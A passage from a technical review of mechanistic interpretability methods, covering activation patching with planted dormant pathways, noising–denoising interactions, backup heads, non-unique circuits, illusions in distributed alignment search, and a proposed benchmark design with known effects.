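For a network, the equivalent of lowering the overlap floor would be to move the patched activation gradually further from its normal range and record when a method's conclusions stop matching the planted mechanism. The planted mechanism should include a pathway that starts to respond at a known distance from that range.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built pathways of this kind into four language models with between 124 million and seven billion parameters. Each added unit computes

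max(0, s − threshold),

where s measures the internal state along a chosen direction. The threshold is slightly above the highest value of s on any benchmark prompt, so the pathway is silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. If a patch produces the intended answer but the answer changes back when Liu and Chen switch the pathway off, the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

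Distance from normal states at the patched site did not identify these cases. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance. Successes through the planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, normal-looking change can tip the decision through the planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The earlier example with k gives another reason not to rely on distance at the patched site, because the patched value, m = 1, is entirely normal and only its combination with b = 0 is unfamiliar.

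A difficulty setting should therefore also measure what happens after the patch. Liu and Chen's test restricts each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, the test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, it fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in only some of these cases.

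Methods that search for an effective patch are especially likely to find such pathways. On the same task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, they were mainly responsible for 81% to 100% of the successes of a method that learns which direction to swap. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This low rate is reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of range, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

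Another approach is to return a patched state to the natural range before continuing the run. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a diffusion model, trained on a language model's activations, that can do this for steered activations. It corrects the activation at the intervention site, so it may miss a conflict between that activation and the rest of the run.

### What unfamiliar states can reveal

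*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the success of some interventions through normally inactive pathways an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. They consider well-supported examples evidence of "latent causal structure", and argue that interpretability methods should be able to discover it. But they agree that someone who wants to understand how a network computes should study the variation that its inputs produce.

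The disagreement is partly about what a patch is meant to prove. Liu and Chen accept that unfamiliar states may not matter for the claim that changing certain activations is enough to control behaviour. A developer who plans to steer the network in the earlier example needs to know that k is 10, because steering could separate m from b and trigger the large response, but k is irrelevant to explaining the network's answer to an ordinary prompt.

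## Heterogeneity: effects that depend on the input and on other components

A network component's effect can vary across inputs, just as a drug can help half its patients and harm the rest, for an average effect of zero. For example, a head can help on one prompt and do nothing on another. Even on a single prompt, a component's effect can depend on the state of the other components, much as one drug may work only alongside another.

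An effect that depends on another component can look like one that depends only on the input. Suppose a network outputs 1 when components A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. On prompts where A is 1, setting it to 0 lowers the output by 1 if B is 1 and changes nothing if B is 0. A researcher who patches only A will see an effect that varies across inputs. Patching B as well reveals that A's effect depends on B.

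### Splitting the noising effect in two

Noising measures a component's effect while the rest of the network processes the clean prompt, a, and denoising measures it while the rest processes the corrupted prompt, a′. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the first is the natural indirect effect (NIE), the second is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the gap between them is the interaction effect (INT):

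INT = NIE − PIE = [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))] − [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)].

Therefore NIE = PIE + INT for any network. In the earlier example with "Paris" and "Rome", the noising effect was 1 and the denoising effect was 2.5, so the interaction is −1.5. The head adds less when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt. This would happen if other components already supplied much of the evidence for "Paris".

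Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around every head and MLP, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with each component's output.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* uses logic gates to illustrate the difference between noising and denoising. Suppose A and B are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and we patch only A.

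| Output | Clean run | A corrupted | A restored | Corrupted run | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An AND gate needs both of its inputs, A and B, so corrupting A breaks it, but if both are corrupted, restoring A alone does not repair it. In an OR gate, B keeps the output at 1 when A is corrupted, so noising A alone does not reveal its effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for such gates in a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The AND gates there almost always combined components with different functions, and the OR gates usually linked components in nearby layers.

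### When noising and denoising agree

The size of the interaction has an upper limit. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream into the measured output. If Ψ is smooth,

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

The interaction is at most the size of the component's change times the size of the bypass's change times the greatest curvature of the output over the region these changes span. It is zero if either change is zero or if the effects of the two changes are additive.

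Suppose the output is m × b, where m and b occupy separate dimensions of the stream, and the clean prompt raises m from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 3. The noising effect of m is 6 and its denoising effect is 0, so the interaction, which is the difference between them, is 6. The curvature is 1, so the limit is also 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Attribution patching would estimate the noising effect of m exactly, because the output is linear in m while b stays fixed. An accurate attribution estimate therefore does not rule out a large interaction.

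The bound suggests that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are similar. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* tests this by ranking all of a model's attention heads by their average effect, once under noising and once under denoising. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
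| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI | All names change, and none repeats | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | All names change, and none repeats | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year changes to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year changes to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Choosing more similar prompts brings the rankings together, but it can also hide components. In the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model has to detect that John appears twice. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names, one name still appears twice, so heads that detect the repetition respond with little difference between the two prompts. Noising then ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repetition, outside the top 26. When no name repeats in the corrupted prompt, noising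 ranks one of them second.

The table lists individual heads in GPT-2 small to show what each ranking misses. The published circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. Its name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, and its S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". In the table, 9.9 means layer 9, head 9, and the effects are changes in the logit difference between the two names.

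| Head | Role | Noising (rank) | Denoising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.11 (20) | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 |

Restoring head 5.5 alone has almost no effect, because the heads it works with are still processing a prompt without a repeated name. Corrupting head 9.9 alone does limited damage, because other heads can also supply the answer. The restoration and corruption rankings are both correct, but they measure different effects. A benchmark that used one as its answer key would penalise a method that accurately measured the other.

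### Removing several components at once

Researchers usually rank single components and then keep or remove a whole set. For two components, the effect of corrupting both is

joint effect = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT, the cross-interaction, is the change in A's noising effect once B is already corrupt. For the AND gate, the joint effect is 1 and the separate effects add up to 2, so xINT is −1. For the OR gate, the joint effect is 1 and the separate effects are both 0, so xINT is +1. These signs are the reverse of those for INT. INT takes A's effect with everything else clean and subtracts its effect with everything else corrupt, while xINT subtracts in the opposite order.

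Larger sets need an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets, so even exact scores for single heads do not determine the effect of removing the whole circuit.

On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, replacing the output of the layer 1 MLP with its average over corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by 0.37, and doing the same in layer 2 lowered it by 0.52. Replacing both lowered it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is replaced, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

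Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, and corrupting them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. A faithfulness test corrupts only the heads outside the circuit, so it would measure the 1.44 drop but miss the 1.08 rise.

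### Backup heads and self-repair

The OR gate is a simple model of a backup head, which looks unimportant until another head fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been making up for part of the loss.

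Any score based on testing one component at a time in the intact network can miss a head that has an effect only when another component is removed. Suppose the output is m + (1 − m) × b, and that m, b and an unrelated component n are all 1. Setting b to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n. If m is first set to 0, b has an effect of 1, while n still has none.

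Gong and colleagues score each head by how much its effect grows after they remove a chosen set of components. In the IOI circuit, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network. When they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the score depends on which heads are removed.

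The 94% is not fully independent evidence for the new score, because the circuit's backups were originally chosen by their effect after the name movers were removed, which is close to what the score measures. The method also requires knowing which components to remove first. On other head groups, without labelled backups, the score's rank agreement with measured repair was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

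A negative INT does not reliably identify a backup either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that four of the eight backups behave like name movers and have negative interactions, yet three of these four gain almost no importance when the name movers fail. Another backup, head 10.2, has an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. INT measures a head's interaction with the rest of the network as a whole, so a strong interaction with one group may not show in the total.

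Researchers also disagree about whether backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output, and a later one always subtracts 0.7 of whatever the first adds. This is about the share of compensation that *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites from *The Hydra Effect*. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.3. The later component appears to make up the other 0.7, although it follows the same rule throughout. Noising and denoising both give an effect of 0.3, so the interaction is zero. This kind of compensation hides part of a component's direct contribution from both measurements, and the interaction doesn't reveal it.

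To separate the two explanations, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their values on one statement to their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of later units at each step. The contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas those of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91).

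This is good evidence against an abrupt switch on that task, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. They measured a single true-or-false answer. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

Both processes may occur in the same model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. They then cut only the direct signal from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as expected from a standing opposition, but the backups did not respond. The backups therefore seem to react through a less direct route, though their reaction could still follow a fixed rule.

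### Why compiled programs hide the problem

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also measures interactions in 129 transformers that Tracr compiled from programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of cases where patching a component changed the output.

This happens because Tracr keeps its variables in separate dimensions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the two inputs, such as by comparing two counts. The program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens only adds up contributions from different positions, so noising and denoising give the same result.

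A method can therefore pass on most of these models even if it cannot handle interactions. It might fail to distinguish noising from denoising, or assume that the effects of single components add up, and its scores would barely drop. The same method could fail badly on IOI in GPT-2 medium, where the two rankings have a correlation of 0.15.

Training a network under intervention, as InterpBench does, probably does not solve this. INT depends on four outputs, two from ordinary runs and two from patched ones, and the training pushes all four towards the values that the program predicts. If it succeeds, the components that stand for the program's variables interact as those variables do. Training on a program without AND or OR gates would therefore give these components almost no interactions. To test whether a method handles interactions, the experimenter has to write them into the program.

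### Circuits that differ across inputs

The effects in the IOI table are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For head 9.9, the published confidence interval implies that the noising effect has a standard deviation of about 0.60, twice its mean of 0.29. If the effects were normally distributed, corrupting this head, which helps on average, would improve the answer on about 31% of the pairs.

Averaging over prompts can also make separate mechanisms look like one. Suppose head A has an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while head B has an effect of 0 on the first half and 1 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.5, as they would if each had an effect of 0.5 on every prompt.

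Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately produced this problem by mixing two tasks in one data set. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and answers a question about one box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. A single circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. A researcher could not tell from those scores that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

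The opposite mistake is to infer different mechanisms from different circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this inference with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and has to answer D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three data samples per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition.

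Most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from rerunning the extraction. On average, pairs of circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model, and pairs from different samples of the same band shared only 1 to 3 percentage points more.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections that appeared in only one condition to the core common to all five. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the condition the connections came from. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. Activations were interchangeable too. When the researchers moved them between bands in these models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the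 time. Most likely, the network has several routes that can do the same job, and small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of these models, removing attention heads damaged only copying, and removing MLPs damaged only lookup. The same analysis now detected the difference, as connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (average transfer was −6%).

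The main result covers one family of models and one kind of variation, although a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement was consistent with it. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, so the study could not detect two bands using the same connection at different positions.

Changing the form of the prompt seems to matter more than changing the frequency of its words. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones, and compared 136 pairs of circuits across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit remained faithful on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. The faithfulness of one circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, for questions about the first object in a list, fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

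The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way failure can mean that one mechanism contains the other. Even this evidence is uncertain, since Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts when they counted failures, but not for the variation between extractions that Bayat Makou and colleagues found.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. On IOI, the circuits of GPT-2 small fell into groups by the order of the names, and those of Pythia-160M by smaller changes in wording. The same heads often appeared in several groups but received different signals in each. A head can therefore be important on every prompt but depend on different information in different prompts, which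 a score for the head's importance cannot show.

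## Why a trained network may not run the planted mechanism

Whoever writes a tabular simulator specifies the whole process that generates the data, so four things about that process are true by construction. Each of them may not hold for a trained network.

| Taken for granted | In the drug simulator | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Named variables | Health, treatment and outcome each have a column | A concept may lie across many neurons, and someone has to choose which |
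| A known equation for each variable | Y = A + 2U | Training fits the outputs and leaves the steps in between open |
| One true structure | Health affects treatment and outcome | Several circuits and algorithms may fit equally well |
| Parts that change separately | A new treatment rule leaves the outcome formula alone | Retraining can change every weight, and one component may serve many functions |

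Compiled networks keep all four because the compiler sets every weight. Training under intervention restores some of them, but only for the kinds of swap used in training.

### The right answers by another route

Pando's example rule was to buy a new car if it is cheap (under $52,500) and a used car if it is expensive. Here are two programs that follow the rule on every car:

- Program 1 checks for "new and cheap" and for "used and expensive", and buys if either is true.
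- Program 2 checks for "new or expensive" and for "used or cheap", and buys if both are true.

Suppose the network is processing a new, cheap car, and a researcher patches in the first check from a used, expensive car. Both programs would buy either car. In Program 1, the patch makes both checks false, so the answer changes to "don't buy". In Program 2, both checks are true for both cars, so the patch changes nothing. A component that carries the first check therefore has a noising effect of 1 in a network running Program 1 and 0 in a network running Program 2, even though the two networks give the same answer for every car. An experimenter who bases the answer key on the rule as written could mark a correct attribution wrong.

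The network may not follow the rule exactly, because Pando required only 95% agreement with it. If the rule's threshold were $52,500, a model with a threshold of $50,000 would pass if fewer than one car in 20 cost between those two amounts.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. (The car rule is also an XOR: buy when exactly one of "new" and "expensive" is true.)

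They searched in two directions, matching the two main strategies in interpretability research. The first starts from a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit as a network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value was consistent with the neuron's inputs. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent readings, not counting readings that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

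The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas equivalent to XOR and tested two of them. A formula passed if they could assign its intermediate steps to neurons so that swapping activations always had the effect the formula predicted. Both formulas passed, with 159 successful assignments in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful assignment, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

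Some of these explanations hardly disagree, since two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra, harmless connection. Running a circuit on its own also removes the rest of the network, so some of the 85 circuits may work only in states that the full network never enters. The result for the two formulas is harder to dismiss, because different algorithms passed a test based on interventions.

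Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control the network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. But a benchmark with a single reference mechanism would mark all the other valid explanations wrong. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but there is evidence that a model may have more than one circuit for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer in parallel. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of non-uniqueness, in which two circuits each preserve a model's performance on a task but share few connections.

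### When the comparison decides the result

A researcher might compare the circuits of two networks that learned the same rule to see whether they use the same mechanism. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the details of the method. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the language Lean. The proof rules were fixed, while names, irrelevant premises and examples varied at random. Some networks were dense, and others were trained with a share of their weights held at zero.

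Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from a dense network and from one with 75% of its weights at zero, and picked the ten most heavily used attention heads in each. They measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads on either list. On prompts that both networks solved, the overlap was 0.666, but most of it came from how the software broke ties, so it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Many heads had equal scores, and the software took tied heads in numerical order in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028.

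The two networks' groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, close to a random baseline of 0.155. This doesn't show that the networks use different algorithms, because the same function can end up in differently numbered heads when networks are trained separately.

The choice of unit can also affect whether a model appears to reuse one circuit for two tasks or to have a separate circuit for each. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for different tasks within the same model. With one discovery method, the circuits in the Gemma-2 models shared most of their components, and those for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. When the unit was a single neuron, circuits in all the models barely overlapped (at most 0.19), except those for two closely related tasks.

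Other results in Sheng and Fu's study were more stable. Some components appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its individual steps. Removing them from the sparse network lowered accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual steps stayed above 99%. This supports the claim that the network needs those components for combined proofs but not for individual steps, even if the circuit isn't unique. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report the type of circuit, the extraction rule and its threshold, the tie-breaking method, the random baseline and the level of comparison.

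### Directions that seem to carry a variable

A network may store a concept across many neurons, so researchers sometimes patch one direction in a component's activation space instead of the whole activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction where patching has the effect an algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, uses a network with three hidden units to show how this search can mislead. For an input x, the units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network copies its input. The table shows a run on input 1, patched from a run on input 5.

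| What is swapped | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as swapping h₃, which carries the signal. But h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂, which can affect the output, is zero on every input. The patch changes the output by using the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to move h₂ away from zero.

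Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Patching a direction that DAS found in the layer 8 MLP lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect after the same correction, lowering the preference by 127.5% instead of 140.7%. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

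Wu and colleagues, who developed DAS, object that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

Wu and colleagues also apply the correction to h₃ in the small network. The part of h₃ that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the direction that carries the signal. This result depends on leaving the shortened direction unscaled. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, but so does rescaling the corrected h₁ + h₂, so the test then accepts both and still does not identify the faithful direction.

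### Mappings that do the work themselves

DAS normally assumes that variables lie along straight directions. A more flexible search could find variables that a network stores in curved or tangled form, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test becomes trivial. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it:

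1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to stand for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the mapping being flexible. The mapping translates the activations into new variables, and after the researcher swaps one of these, it translates the result back into activations. Since the original activations identify both inputs, the mapping can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and produce an activation that makes the network give this answer. The mapping then implements the algorithm, regardless of what the network was computing.

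In experiments, this worked even when the fifth assumption was false. On IOI, Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as the mapping and got perfect results with language models whose weights were still random. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

The flexible mappings worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed these mappings, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a test always will. Restricting the search to linear mappings also helps, but it assumes that networks represent causal variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained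 large language model, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks.

Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used rotations followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions. They looked for a variable that no competent model of English should have, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They found one in Pythia-1B, and patching it had a strong effect. The mapping had combined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects with another that controls verb number. Unlike h₂ in the small network, the second direction may be active in ordinary use, but the model never sets it according to gender.

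The same team found a more plausible case in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes the carried 1 as a variable that a model might use. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations alone could not find it, but the slightly more flexible mapping found two dimensions that controlled the tens digit as a carry should. Deleting those dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need them to add, though other components might have compensated. A benchmark that gave credit for controlling the carry would have counted this result as a success.

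*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without this agreement showing where the network represents each variable. Assigning variables to components before training avoids part of the problem, because the answer key then fixes each variable's location. However, a method that learns its own mapping can still find a different one that works.

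### Who chooses the variables

Someone has to define a concept before looking for it in a network. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that the choice of definition comes before causal inference and that no formal method can validate it. It borrows an example from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, in which the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change. Similarly, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness without increasing the provider's legal liability" are different variables, and an attention head could affect one without affecting the other.

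The essay suggests describing each variable in ordinary language, having a language model judge whether texts fit the description, and checking a sample of the model's labels by hand. Researchers should then publish the labelling procedure as well as their code. In the comments, a reader asked whether unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, would avoid the subjective choice. The author replied that this only moves the choice to the algorithm and how it represents the data.

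The argument applies to claims about human concepts. It is weak when applied to an exact patching effect, which requires no concept, or to a planted rule about a car's price, because the experimenter has defined the rule's variables.

### Unstated assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. They list the main assumptions behind four kinds of method.

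| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal pathway; patching does not activate dormant ones; the output measure captures the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | The learned features are the network's own; they do not split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matter are missing |
| Causal abstraction (including DAS) | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention; the search finds a real match and not an artefact |
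| Probing with deletion | The concept is in a small, local part of the network; deletion removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept |

Lin and Liu then audited ten papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying why the claim followed, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu object that "validation is not identification." The other two papers, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the claim separate.

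The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them. An extension to 30 papers again found no section on assumptions, but the two coders saw only abstracts and details such as title and venue, which would rarely reveal whether a paper had one. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers as substituting a score for an argument, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

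The list of assumptions is useful regardless of the counts, because an experimenter can deliberately break one of them in a network with a planted mechanism, for instance by adding a dormant pathway, as Liu and Chen did.

### Lessons from a microprocessor

The fourth assumption behind a simulator is that its parts can change separately. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what happens when researchers assume this of a system that works differently. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its overall design down to its 3,510 transistors.

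One experiment removed each transistor from a chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game fails if it needs the part that is broken. A researcher who called some of the 385 "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be wrong about their function, even though the measured effects are correct, and the description probably wouldn't hold for a fourth game.

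Researchers can misread a neural network in the same way if a component that seems specific to one task serves many others. Networks may also have backup components, which the chip lacks. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation over and over. InterpBench's networks come close to this because each runs one small program.

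Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on complex systems that people already understand, and InterpBench follows this idea. The argument for it is that it reduces many doubts about a method to whether the test network is realistic enough. If it isn't, researchers can build a more realistic one.

The objection is that the more realistic a network is, the harder it is to know its mechanism. Researchers who train a network in the ordinary way cannot be sure that it learned the intended algorithm. They can force it to learn that algorithm, but then the training or the algorithm itself may be unlike anything in a real model. The same trade-off applies to the chip, which people understand only because they designed it. A higher score on InterpBench is therefore harder to interpret than a higher score on a coding test, where the right answer doesn't depend on how anyone built the model.

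Better training can still make a network imitate the program more closely, as strict training did for InterpBench. Experimenters can also measure how far the network differs from the program before they test any interpretability method. To do this, they patch the trained network in ways that its training did not include and compare its responses with the program's.

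## Designing and scoring a test with known effects

Experimenters cannot tell whether a method is wrong until they know what the test network does, so a test has to start by comparing the network with its program. The design below is a proposal based on the evidence in the earlier sections, not a published protocol.

### The program and the estimand

The task has three inputs, A, B and N, which are each 0 or 1. The program ignores N and computes

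Y = 2A + B + γAB,

where γ (gamma) sets the strength of the interaction between A and B. The network is a small transformer with four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. One head carries A, one carries B, one carries N, and an MLP in a later layer computes γAB. The other 16 of the 20 components have no role. Strict training under intervention, as in InterpBench, ties the variables to their components and penalises effects from all the others. An extra loss term keeps N readable from its head, which makes that head a decoy that carries information but has no effect. The experimenter assigns the heads at random within a layer, as Gupta and colleagues did, so that a method cannot score well by favouring particular positions.

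The estimand is each component's average noising effect, measured as a fall in Y. In the clean prompts, A is always 1 and B is 1 half the time. In the corrupted prompts, both are 0.

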